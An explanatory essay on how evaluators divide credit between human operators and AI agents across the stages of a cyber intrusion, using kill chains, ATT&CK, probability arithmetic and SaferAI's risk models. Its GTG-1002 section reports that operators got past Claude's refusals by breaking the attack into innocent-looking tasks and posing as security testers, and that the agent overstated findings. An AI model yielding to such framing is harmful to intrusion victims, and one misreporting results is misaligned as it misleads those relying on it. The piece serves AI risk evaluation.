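# Dividing credit between humans and AI agents across the stages of a cyber intrusion

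## What a kill chain is and why credit for an intrusion is disputed

In a cyber intrusion, someone enters a computer network without permission, usually to steal data or disrupt the owner's systems. The attacker has to pick a target, get in, gain enough control to move around, and reach the data or systems they are after. People used to do most of this by hand with ordinary software, but AI agents can now do some of it. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to issue commands and act on the results. The operator is the human who directs the agent, assists it, or takes over from it.

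When a human operator and an AI agent complete an intrusion together, evaluators want to know how much of the result each made possible. AI developers use the answer when deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards. The answer is hard to get, partly because people usually describe an intrusion as a chain.

### The intrusion kill chain

"Kill chain" is a military term. US planners divide an attack on a target into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which form a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole attack. Three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin applied the idea to computer networks in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), which describes an intrusion as seven stages in a fixed order. The attacker researches and selects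 a target (reconnaissance), packages malicious code for delivery (weaponization), sends it (delivery), triggers it (exploitation), plants something that keeps a foothold (installation), opens a channel back to the outside (command and control), and then pursues the goal of the intrusion, such as stealing data (actions on objectives).

They meant the model for defenders. Since the attacker must get through every stage, "just one mitigation breaks the chain". They illustrated this with three attempts by one attacker over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery, studied it, and found an exploit they had no defence against. In March the attacker repackaged the same exploit, sent it by a new route, and got past the defences at both of those stages. The attempt still failed because the defenders had a mitigation at a later stage. By June they had protection at every stage from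 weaponization to command and control. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that even a skilled and patient attacker has no inherent advantage, so long as the defenders learn faster than the attacker changes. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* still presents the model as a list of what adversaries must complete to reach their objective.

In 2011, nobody needed to ask who deserved credit for a stage, because the same people, or at least the same organisation, carried out every stage. The intrusions that worried Hutchins and colleagues were "manually operated", and they described command and control as the point at which intruders get their "hands on the keyboard" inside the target.

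### ATT&CK, which has no fixed order

The other common description of intrusions is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started in 2013 and revises twice a year. Its top level consists of tactics, the goals behind an attacker's actions. MITRE lists 15 tactics for company networks. Many descriptions still give 14, which was correct until MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" in April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). The level below consists of techniques, the ways of achieving those goals, and MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026) lists 227 of them.

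MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the tactics as unordered, so the list of fifteen is not a longer kill chain. It also notes that they may not all occur in a single intrusion, because an attacker's goals change along the way. An attacker may explore a network, move to another machine and explore again from there. One who gets in through an administrator's account may not need higher permissions. *MITRE ATT&CK®: Design and Philosophy* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) treats tactics as "tags", so one technique can carry several. Its example of a recurring tactic is execution, the running of the attacker's code, which often accompanies both the first entry and the later spread to other machines. The paper classes the kill chain as a high-level model, useful for showing an attacker's broad goals but poor at showing how one action relates to another.

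Evaluators who want to attach probabilities to an intrusion need the kill chain's order and ATT&CK's finer vocabulary. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses ATT&CK to split attacks into steps and then estimates each step's chance of success with and without AI. Evaluators also have to define where each stage ends. For measurement, a stage is one link of the chain whose completion somebody can check, such as gaining an administrator's permissions. Some tactics, such as stealth, make awkward stages because the attacker has to keep them up throughout the intrusion and never completes them.

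Most stage names in use come from ATT&CK, and MITRE's definitions come down to a line each.

| Stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information for planning the attack |
| Initial access | Gets into the network |
| Execution | Runs malicious code on a machine there |
| Persistence | Keeps the foothold from being lost |
| Privilege escalation | Gains higher-level permissions |
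| Credential access | Steals account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Works out what the network contains |
| Lateral movement | Moves through the network from one machine to others |
| Command and control | Communicates with the compromised machines in order to control them |
| Collection | Gathers the data that serves the goal |
| Exfiltration | Takes the data out of the network |
| Impact | Manipulates, interrupts or destroys systems or data |

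### Success at a stage, given the stages before it

An attacker can attempt a late stage only after completing the earlier ones. The success rate at a late stage is therefore a conditional probability, meaning the probability of success given that the attacker got through the earlier stages.

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts on a test network. It gains initial access in 40 of them, and in 10 of those 40 it goes on to complete lateral movement, which the testers define as reaching one particular machine. Measured against all the attempts, lateral movement succeeded 10% of the time. Measured against the attempts that got far enough to try it, the figure is 10 out of 40, or 25%. That second figure is the conditional probability, and the usual notation has a vertical bar that stands for "given":

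P(lateral movement | initial access) = P(both) / P(initial access) = 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25

Both percentages are correct. The whole two-stage attack succeeds 10% of the time, and the agent succeeds 25% of the time once it is inside. The other 60 attempts provide no evidence about the agent's lateral movement, because it never got to try. Conditional stage success is the probability that a stage succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, however many stages there are.

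If a skilled person supplies the initial access every time and the agent still completes lateral movement in a quarter of its tries, the pair succeeds in about 25 attempts out of 100. The agent alone succeeded in 10, and its abilities have not improved. The unchanged lateral movement rate is a big assumption, because the person may leave the agent in a better or worse starting position than it would have reached alone. How much of the credit for those 25 successes belongs to the agent?

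### Three arrangements

Answering that requires comparing the same intrusion attempted by a human alone, by an agent alone, and by a human and an agent working as a team and dividing the stages.

A human working "alone" does not have the AI system under study but keeps all other tools and resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes trials of AI assistance as comparisons with existing tools or other resources such as search engines, which is fairer than a comparison with a person who has nothing. An agent working "alone" gets no human help after a person has chosen the goal and started the run. A team has at least one handoff, a point at which one party continues from the position the other has reached.

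Hacking competitions offer a small-scale version of the comparison. In a "capture the flag" contest, players solve security puzzles and prove it by producing a hidden string of text, the flag. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared four autonomous agents with human teams on the same challenges. The agents got the same information as the humans and up to three attempts at each challenge, and they ran on the same Claude models that the humans could consult through an assistant. Because the models were the same, a difference in results is more likely to come from how the AI was used than from its raw ability. The study also found that people often held the collaboration back through poor prompting and gaps in their knowledge of the field, so a team won't necessarily beat the agent it contains. But a flag is a single result, and it doesn't show who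 made which part of a longer intrusion possible.

### Two cases that people read differently

Suppose a human operator breaks into a company's network and then hands over to an AI agent. The agent gains higher permissions, explores the network, moves to the machine with the valuable data and takes the data out. One observer will report that an AI carried out most of a cyberattack, while another will reply that the AI did not break into the network.

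In the reverse case, the agent does nearly everything, from the first research to the second-to-last machine, then gets stuck, and the operator finishes. The human's part looks tiny, but the intrusion would have failed without it.

The kill chain makes both cases harder to settle. If breaking any one link stops the attack, which helps the defender, then every link was necessary. Whoever supplied a link can therefore be credited with the entire result, on the ground that the attack would have failed without it. The operator and the agent both pass that test, so each can be given full credit, and their shares add up to 200%.

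If credit is divided by counting stages, the result depends on which list of stages is used. Suppose the operator does everything up to and including the command and control channel, and the agent does everything after it. Hutchins and colleagues put all later activity, including lateral movement, into their seventh stage, so on their chain the operator did six stages and the agent one. Under ATT&CK, the operator in the same intrusion might cover six tactics (reconnaissance, preparing resources, initial access, execution, persistence, command and control) and the agent another six (privilege escalation, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, exfiltration), which raises the agent's share from a seventh to a half. MITRE's revisions to ATT&CK can also change the share. Strom and colleagues recount that collection was part of exfiltration until MITRE separated them.

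Counting stages also gives easy and hard ones equal weight. The operator may have got in with a password that any amateur could have obtained, or through a previously unknown flaw that would take an expert months to find. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) calls a stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker a bottleneck. It identifies bottlenecks using records of real breaches and experts' estimates of the relative costs of the phases of past attacks. If the only bottleneck in an intrusion was the way in, and the operator found it, a long list of later stages completed by the agent is weak evidence that the agent mattered much. Evaluators have to find out separately whether the way in was the bottleneck, because a record of who did what doesn't show how hard each stage was.

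### What the answer is for

People who divide the credit for an intrusion usually want to settle one of two questions, and the two need different comparisons.

In a misuse assessment, evaluators ask what the AI adds to a person's abilities, usually called uplift. Organisations use the term inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists some of the conflicts: researchers at the think tank RAND have applied it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute has tied it to bad actors and real-world harm, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human performance involved. For intrusions, uplift is best defined as the change in attackers' success, which can be zero or negative, caused by access to an AI system, relative to a stated baseline. Any claim of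 uplift must specify who the attackers are and what they would otherwise have used, because a result for novices may not hold for experts.

In an autonomy assessment, evaluators ask what the agent can do without human help, so they don't need to compare it with an unaided human or account for an operator's skill.

An invented example shows how much uplift and autonomy can differ. An agent alone completes a test intrusion in 15% of attempts. A novice succeeds in 1% of attempts alone and 20% with the agent, while an expert succeeds in 60% alone and 65% with the agent. The uplift is therefore 19 percentage points for the novice and 5 for the expert, but the autonomy figure is 15% in both cases. An evaluator who has only observed the expert and the agent working together knows the 65% success rate but can't calculate uplift or autonomy from it.

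AI developers have written both questions into their safety policies. Their cyber thresholds are the levels of capability at which a company must do further testing or strengthen its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds are converging on two, "non-expert uplift" and "autonomous cyberattack". It lists a Microsoft threshold for meaningful uplift to attackers of low to medium skill, and a Meta threshold for the automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network. The Forum acknowledges that no one has precisely defined "significant" uplift.

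The assessment of the disputed cases depends on whether the concern is autonomy or misuse. An agent that needs a person to get it into a network has not shown that it can attack one by itself, however much it does afterwards. The same run could be alarming as evidence of misuse risk if many people can get into a network but few know what to do next. When an agent does nearly everything and then gets stuck, the assessment of autonomy depends on how much help is too much. According to the Forum, most of the policies cover attacks that are fully "or mostly" automated, and it matters a great deal whether the operator at the end approved a step the agent had already worked out or solved a problem the agent could not. The assessment of misuse depends on whether a novice could have done that last part.

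## Computing the chance of a full intrusion from its stages

Misuse and autonomy assessments both depend on end-to-end success, which means completing every required stage in one attempt. Evaluators can calculate the end-to-end success rate by multiplying the success rates for each stage, where each rate is conditional on success in the earlier stages.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts at an intrusion with three required stages: initial access, lateral movement and exfiltration. It gets in 400 times. In 320 of those 400 attempts it completes lateral movement, and in 160 of those 320 it takes the data out. The whole intrusion succeeds in 160 attempts out of 1,000, or 16%. The conditional rates give the same answer, because each numerator cancels the next denominator:

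400/1,000 × 320/400 × 160/320 = 160/1,000

With s1, s2 and s3 for success at the three stages, and a comma for "and", the general form is

P(s1, s2, s3) = P(s1) × P(s2 | s1) × P(s3 | s1, s2)

This is the chain rule of probability. A fourth stage would add the factor P(s4 | s1, s2, s3), and so on for any number of stages.

The chain rule is exact, and it doesn't assume that the stages are independent. Two stages are independent if success at one leaves the chance of success at the other unchanged. Suppose a single password opens both the network and the file server, and the attacker has it in half of all attempts. Each stage then succeeds half the time, but an attacker who passes the first always passes the second. The chain rule correctly gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while treating the stages as independent would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The calculation assumes independence only when someone replaces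 a conditional rate with a different one, such as the rate from testing that stage by itself.

Long chains are hard to complete even for a capable attacker. Ten stages at 90% each give an end-to-end rate of only 35%.

### The human, the agent and the team

A hypothetical human operator is good at getting in and taking data out, but poor at lateral movement. The agent in the example above has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

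| Who does the stages | Initial access | Lateral movement | Exfiltration | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.072 |
| Agent alone | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Human, agent, human | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.576 |

The team succeeds eight times as often as the human alone because the agent's rate at lateral movement is eight times the human's, and the two rows are the same at every other stage. The team succeeds 3.6 times as often as the agent alone because the human's rate is twice the agent's at initial access and 1.8 times the agent's at exfiltration.

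Complementary strengths multiply in this way because a failure at one stage wastes the successes before it. In 1,000 attempts, the human gets in 800 times, but only 80 of those attempts get through lateral movement. If the agent handles that stage, 640 get through, so the human, who is good at exfiltration, gets to try it 640 times instead of 80. If the human and the agent instead attacked the same target separately, with independent results, at least one of them would succeed only 22% of the time, far less often than the two working together.

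There are five other ways to divide the stages. Human-agent-agent gives 0.32, agent-agent-human 0.288, human-human-agent 0.04, agent-human-human 0.036 and agent-human-agent 0.02. The chance of a full intrusion is at least as high as the agent's alone whenever the agent handles lateral movement, and no higher than the human's alone whenever the human does. If the agent were as weak as the human at that stage, no division of the work would beat 0.072, the human's chance alone.

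Like the earlier example of a skilled person handing over to an agent, the 0.576 figure assumes that each party's success rate at a stage doesn't depend on who did the earlier stages.

### AND, OR and CHOICE

An attacker may have several ways to complete a stage. Security analysts draw these cases as attack trees, with the attacker's goal at the top and the steps towards it branching out below. Weiss first proposed them as "threat logic trees", according to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), and Schneier, Salter and Moore made them popular.

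Where branches meet, a "gate" specifies which of them must succeed. An AND gate requires all of them, and an OR gate requires at least one. Classic attack trees have only these two (*An ontological lens on attack trees*, 2025). SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, also uses a third, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls CHOICE. It applies where any one step would be enough but trying one rules out the others. The paper's example is an attacker who can take data out over the network or have an insider carry it out on a USB stick, but can't do both because of the risk of exposure.

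Take two steps that succeed independently, one with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.4.

| Gate | What the attacker needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both steps | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| OR | Either step, and can try both | 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.70 |
| CHOICE | Either step, but can try only one | 0.50 with the better step, 0.45 with a random pick |

For OR, the attacker fails only if both steps fail, which happens 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time, so the chance of success is 70%. For CHOICE, the result depends on how well the attacker picks.

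The difference between OR and CHOICE matters for uplift. Suppose an attacker already has a route that works 50% of the time, and an AI model supplies a second one that works 40% of the time. The attacker's chance of success rises to 70% under OR but stays at 50% under CHOICE, because a sensible attacker sticks with the first route.

Unlike the chain rule, the OR calculation in the table assumes independence. If the second route works only on targets where the first one works too, the chance stays at 0.5. If the two never work on the same target, the chance is 0.9. An evaluator who knows only the two separate rates can't tell where in that range the true chance lies.

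Routes can also share a step. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives the example of a pickpocket who succeeds through skill or luck, but must walk next to the victim either way. If the thief gets next to the victim with probability 0.5, and skill then works with probability 0.8 and luck with probability 0.6, the skill route has a total probability of 0.4 and the luck route 0.3. Combining these totals with the OR formula gives 0.58, which is impossible because the thief gets next to the victim only half the time. The correct method counts the shared step once, which gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.46. Murray and colleagues follow this method when paths overlap.

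For simplicity, the model also leaves out the "leak" term that modellers normally add to cover routes nobody thought of. It is not presented as including every path to success. If attackers have routes that the model lacks, its estimates will tend to be too low.

### SaferAI's model of an attack

SaferAI has used this arithmetic to build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. It chose the nine from 560 possible combinations of types of attacker, target and method because they seemed plausible, representative and open to help from AI. The attacks range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state agency stealing weapons designs.

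Each model estimates annual harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. In one scenario, criminal groups of about ten people break into small businesses through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steal data, encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. SaferAI's best estimates for this scenario without AI help are ten groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which gives roughly $100 million of harm a year.

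To calculate the 6.4% from the attack's stages, SaferAI started with the ATT&CK tactics (there were 14 at the time) and kept those whose failure would make the whole attack fail. It dropped persistence because a fast attacker can manage without it. It dropped credential access and defence evasion mainly because other tactics already covered them, and counting them again would have lowered the overall chance twice for the same obstacle. Of the remaining eleven tactics, SaferAI set reconnaissance and resource development (preparing the tools for the attack) at 100%. The table gives its estimates for the other nine. Each range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so SaferAI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it.

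| Required tactic | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Execution | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Discovery | 85% | 70% to 95% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Collection | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Command and control | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 70% to 90% |
| Impact | 80% | 60% to 90% |

The best estimates multiply to 6.4%, although none of them is below 50%. (The total covers only the technical attack. SaferAI estimates separately that about 30% of victims then pay.)

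In the model, each tactic either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every tactic does. The model therefore leaves out partial success, such as stealing half the data, and optional steps that would improve the attacker's chances. SaferAI accepts both simplifications because they reduce the number of quantities to estimate.

The baseline figures come from incident statistics and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert then reviewed them. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one person and shows only that the reviewer noticed planted errors.

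To estimate the effect of AI, SaferAI recruited nine cybersecurity experts. The experts estimated the probability that a given attacker would succeed at a given step using an AI model able to solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. The process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario, the small-business ransomware attack.

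For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model to play five invented experts. Human experts and the model both estimated the ransomware scenario, and the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as damage were up to 70% lower than theirs. The probabilities seem more reliable than the quantities, but agreement between two sets of estimates doesn't show that either is right, and SaferAI has not yet checked its models against data on real incidents.

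### From separate estimates to a range

SaferAI combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect which others. In these models, the AI's test score is at the start, with arrows to the steps it could affect. Murray and colleagues chose a network because attack trees are easy to follow but deal poorly with causes that affect several steps at once and with uncertainty about the numbers. The network still contains tree-like fragments with AND, OR and CHOICE gates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a report from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, also models AI cyber risk with Bayesian networks.

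Multiplying all the low figures in the table gives 0.1% instead of 6.4%, and multiplying all the high ones gives 43%. That range is too wide to be useful. It is also misleading, because the true values are unlikely to all be at the bottom of their ranges, or all at the top.

SaferAI instead uses Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. It first turns each estimate into a curve showing how plausible each value is. A computer then draws one value for every step and multiplies them together. After many thousands of rounds, the products form a distribution that gives SaferAI a middle value and a range. The range reflects uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, not the luck of individual attacks.

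In each round, all the values come from the same expert. Someone who is optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the next, and sampling by expert preserves that pattern. Suppose one expert thinks two steps each have a 0.9 chance of success and another thinks 0.3. Multiplying each expert's values gives a 0.81 and a 0.09 chance that both steps succeed, which average 0.45. If the computer mixed the experts' answers freely, it would sometimes pair a 0.9 with a 0.3, and the average would fall to 0.36.

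### What the stage figures mean

SaferAI sets reconnaissance at 100% because an attacker who fails at it never launches the attack, so the failure is counted as fewer attempts. The 6.4% therefore applies only to businesses where the attackers have already found a vulnerable web application, not to every business they looked at. AI can still help with reconnaissance, but the benefit appears in later stages. If an AI tool picked better targets and raised initial access from 60% to 75%, the total would rise from 6.4% to 8.0%. That total would be correct, but the model would show the entire gain at initial access.

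Repeated tactics are a different problem, because the model has only one probability for lateral movement, which has to cover every move an attacker makes between machines. Suppose an attacker must move three times. The first move succeeds 70% of the time, and each later one succeeds 95% of the time because the same method tends to work again. The combined probability is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 63%. If every move were as hard as the first, it would be about 34%. Experts have to estimate the number of moves and combine the probabilities in their heads, and SaferAI acknowledges that its simple question makes the estimates somewhat less accurate.

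Dividing credit between the stages of an attack requires estimates for each stage, even if asking experts directly for the total annual damage turns out to predict that total better. In the discussion under SaferAI's essay *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one critic argued that the direct question would be more accurate because profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses push defenders to improve. An expert estimating the total can allow for both effects, but a model that multiplies fixed quantities can't. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may be imagining different attacks. It conceded that its models treat their quantities as independent and that it had not compared the two methods. Its better argument is that a total alone doesn't show where the risk comes from.

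### Whether the previous stage is enough

The chain rule requires each stage's probability given *all* the earlier stages. In its technical account of the models, SaferAI instead asks experts for each tactic's probability given only the one before it. SaferAI reasons that the whole attack fails if any tactic fails, so conditioning on the previous tactic gives the same result as conditioning on all the earlier ones.

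The shortcut works if an attempt can pass a stage only after passing every earlier one. In the example of 1,000 attempts, an attempt counts as having completed lateral movement only if the agent had already got in. Every attempt that passed stage two therefore also passed stage one, so P(s3 | s2) equals P(s3 | s1, s2).

Without that condition, the shortcut can give the wrong probability. Let s1 and s2 be independent flips of a fair coin, with heads as success, and let s3 copy the result of s1. All three succeed whenever the first two flips both land heads, so the chain rule gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4. But s3 depends only on s1, which is independent of s2, so P(s3 | s2) is 1/2 and the shortcut gives 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. The shortcut can also overestimate the probability. If s3 were always the opposite of s1, the three could never succeed together, but the shortcut would still give 1/8.

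SaferAI's justification holds in both coin examples, since the whole attempt fails if any flip fails, but the shortcut still gives the wrong answer. The shortcut needs a stronger condition, that nobody can pass a later stage without having passed the earlier ones. ATT&CK tactics don't guarantee this. For instance, an attacker can explore a network without having gained higher permissions, so "given that discovery succeeded" could include attempts in which privilege escalation failed.

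The error may have had little effect in practice, because someone asked about an attacker at a late step will probably picture one who has completed all the earlier steps. SaferAI's notes suggest this. In the ransomware model, collection comes immediately after lateral movement, but the reasoning behind collection's 90% assumes that the attacker has also completed privilege escalation, three places earlier in the list. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* defines each tactic's probability as conditional on success in all previous tactics, as the chain rule requires. Wording the question to experts this way would remove the ambiguity without requiring any more estimates.

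## Recording which stages the human and the agent carried out

The success rate at a stage depends on who carries it out, so evaluators dividing credit for an actual intrusion have to find out who did what. They usually do this from logs, which are time-stamped records of commands, messages and results. They put the results in a table with a row for each stage and a column for each party. To fill it in, they have to decide what to count, where each stage ends, and who did the work recorded in each log entry.

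### What to count

Evaluators usually summarize such a table by the activity share, the fraction of the recorded actions that one party carried out. This share depends heavily on what the evaluator counts as an action. It could be a command (one instruction to a computer), a step (a group of commands with a single purpose, such as listing the machines on a network), or a decision (a choice that changes what happens next, such as which machine to target). An evaluator can also count hours of work instead of actions.

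Suppose a human breaks into a network by hand, an agent moves through it to the file server, and the two take the data out together. Each cell in the table gives the human's count first and the agent's second.

| Stage | Commands | Steps | Decisions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 40 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Lateral movement | 0 / 900 | 0 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 2 |
| Exfiltration | 10 / 50 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
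| Total | 50 / 950 | 5 / 11 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 3 |
| Agent's share | 95% | 69% | 40% | 33% |

The agent did 95% or 33% of this intrusion, depending on the column. Agents get a larger share when the evaluator counts commands, because they work fast and try many things that fail. Their speed lowers their share of the hours, and the evaluator also has to decide whether ten copies of an agent running for an hour count as one hour or ten. Counting steps is less sensitive to speed, but the evaluator has to choose how to group commands into steps. Decisions come closest to what people mean by being in charge, but they are the hardest to count because an agent may make hundreds of small choices and the evaluator has to say which ones mattered.

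Counting commands can make an agent's role look smaller when the agent improves. If a better agent crossed the same network with 90 commands instead of 900, its share of the commands would fall from 95% to 74%. Scripts cause a similar problem, because one command can start thousands of actions.

The best unit depends on the purpose. Counting hours helps readers estimate how much labour the agent saved, while counting decisions helps them assess its autonomy. An evaluator who publishes a single percentage should at least name the unit and give the raw counts, so that readers can calculate the percentage in other units.

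### Where a stage ends and whose work it was

Each stage has to end at an event in the log. Testers might decide that initial access ends when the attacker first runs a command on a machine inside the network, and that lateral movement ends when the attacker reaches the file server. Every log entry between those two events then counts as lateral movement.

Sorting by time like this is simple, but it puts some work in the wrong row. The agent might find the password for the stolen data while still looking for the file server, and use it an hour later. Sorting by purpose would put the search and the theft in the same row, but the person coding the log would have to guess what each command was for. Attackers also return to earlier activities, so "discovery" may cover five separate stretches of the log. Either rule can work if the evaluator writes it down before coding starts. Otherwise, a coder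 who already thinks the agent did most of the work can credit the doubtful entries to the agent.

Each entry also needs a label of human, agent or joint. The account that issued a command is a poor guide, because a person may paste in a command that the agent wrote, and an agent may run one that a person dictated. It is safer to record who chose the action and who carried it out, and to label the entry joint when they differ.

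If the table uses "human approval" both when the operator agreed to the agent's plan and when the operator rewrote a plan that would have failed, readers can't tell whether the agent needed help. A count of how often the operator changed or refused a plan would show whether it did.

Stages that the human and the agent carried out together should be recorded in a separate category. In the example, the human carried out one stage, the agent carried out another, and they carried out the third together. Splitting the joint stage evenly would credit the agent with half of the stages, but the even split is a guess that nothing in the log supports.

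### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known real case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run commands, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a few of them.

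Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently and that humans contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In a shorter web version of the report, Anthropic adds that each hacking campaign needed a human at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points". The full report describes the campaign phase by phase, so readers can draw up a rough table of what the humans and the AI did at each stage.

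| Phase | What Claude did | What the humans did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Very little | Chose targets, built the attack framework, persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Nearly all of it, on several targets at once | Gave the initial direction |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Found them, wrote the exploits and ran them | Reviewed the findings and approved exploitation |
| Credentials and lateral movement | Collected credentials, tested them and moved between systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
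| Data collection | Extracted the data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take out |
| Documentation | All of it | None |

Anthropic describes two episodes in enough detail to compare different ways of measuring the division of work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human spent two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes. Claude's share of the working time was therefore between 86% and 99% in both episodes. Anthropic also lists the individual actions, 23 by Claude and 4 by humans, which makes Claude's share 85%. But two of the humans' four actions were approvals, and Claude gave none.

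Anthropic hasn't published a count or coding rule behind its 80 to 90% figure. It says it relied on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the operation's peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, and measuring by volume favours an agent. In the full report, the figure is a share of "tactical work", which leaves out strategy and preparation. In the web version, it is a share of "the campaign", which would seem to include them. The evidence fits "tactical work" better.

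The last stage shows why it is worth recording who chose an action separately from who carried it out. According to Anthropic's November report, Claude downloaded the results and a human approved the final targets for exfiltration. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later Anthropic study (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026), describes the final data extraction as "human-directed", although it ran through Claude's tools. The two accounts are compatible if a person decided what to download and the agent downloaded it. A coder with only one column could enter the theft, the purpose of the operation, as either the human's work or the agent's.

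### Why 80 to 90% of the work is not 80 to 90% of the credit

An agent can issue most of the commands in an intrusion without having caused most of its success, or any of it. In the earlier example of a human-agent-human team, the agent handled lateral movement and raised the chance of a full intrusion eightfold, from 7.2% for the human alone to 57.6%. Suppose the agent issued 900 of that team's 1,000 commands, an activity share of 90%. Now replace the human with one who is as good as the agent at lateral movement. The agent's activity share and the team's chance of success stay the same, but the agent no longer improves that chance, because this human would also succeed 57.6% of the time alone.

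A log records only what happened, but to tell the two teams apart, an evaluator has to know what would have happened if the human had done the agent's stage. One way to measure this is removal loss, the fraction of end-to-end success that disappears after such a swap.

GTG-1002 may be closer to the second team than the 80 to 90% suggests. Anthropic describes a well-resourced and professionally coordinated group, which might have broken into the same organisations by hand with more people and more time. In that case, the AI's main contribution, still a serious one, was to let the group attack about 30 targets with little human labour. In SaferAI's terms, the AI would have raised the number of attempts per year and left the chance of success per attempt roughly unchanged. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on later cases, looks for uplift in the speed, scale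 and depth of an operation. Speed and scale can grow a great deal without any change in the chance that one intrusion succeeds.

A small share of the activity can also be indispensable. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, and the operators got around the training by breaking the attack into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for legitimate security firms testing defences. That may have taken only a few messages, but if Claude had refused, it would have done none of the tactical work. The importance of the operators' approvals is harder to judge. The operators may have stopped Claude from making mistakes that would have exposed them, or they may have approved everything, in which case the campaign would have gone the same way without the approvals. Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators rejected a request.

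Some evidence suggests that human checking mattered. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to validate its results. Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. False leads also inflate the activity share, because they count as agent activity without advancing the intrusion.

Most of the roughly 30 targets were not breached, so a figure for how the human and the agent divided the work across the whole campaign mainly describes failed attempts. The few successful intrusions may have involved either more human work than the rest or less.

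Outside experts doubted Anthropic's description at the time. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a view that Anthropic had inflated the AI's autonomy and understated the human role, and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a similar split. TechRadar accepts that the AI carried out roughly 80 to 90% of the attack but still calls the human input vital. These claims are compatible, because an AI can do most of the work in an attack that still could not happen without people. TechRadar's reason for calling the human input vital, that AI can't think for itself and can only copy, is weak. A better reason is that people chose the targets, built the framework and persuaded Claude to cooperate.

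### What 832 banned accounts show

Guru and colleagues did this kind of coding on a much larger scale. They took 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, summarized what each had done, and matched the summaries to ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics in ATT&CK at the time. They kept only accounts with enough detail to code, so the sample isn't random.

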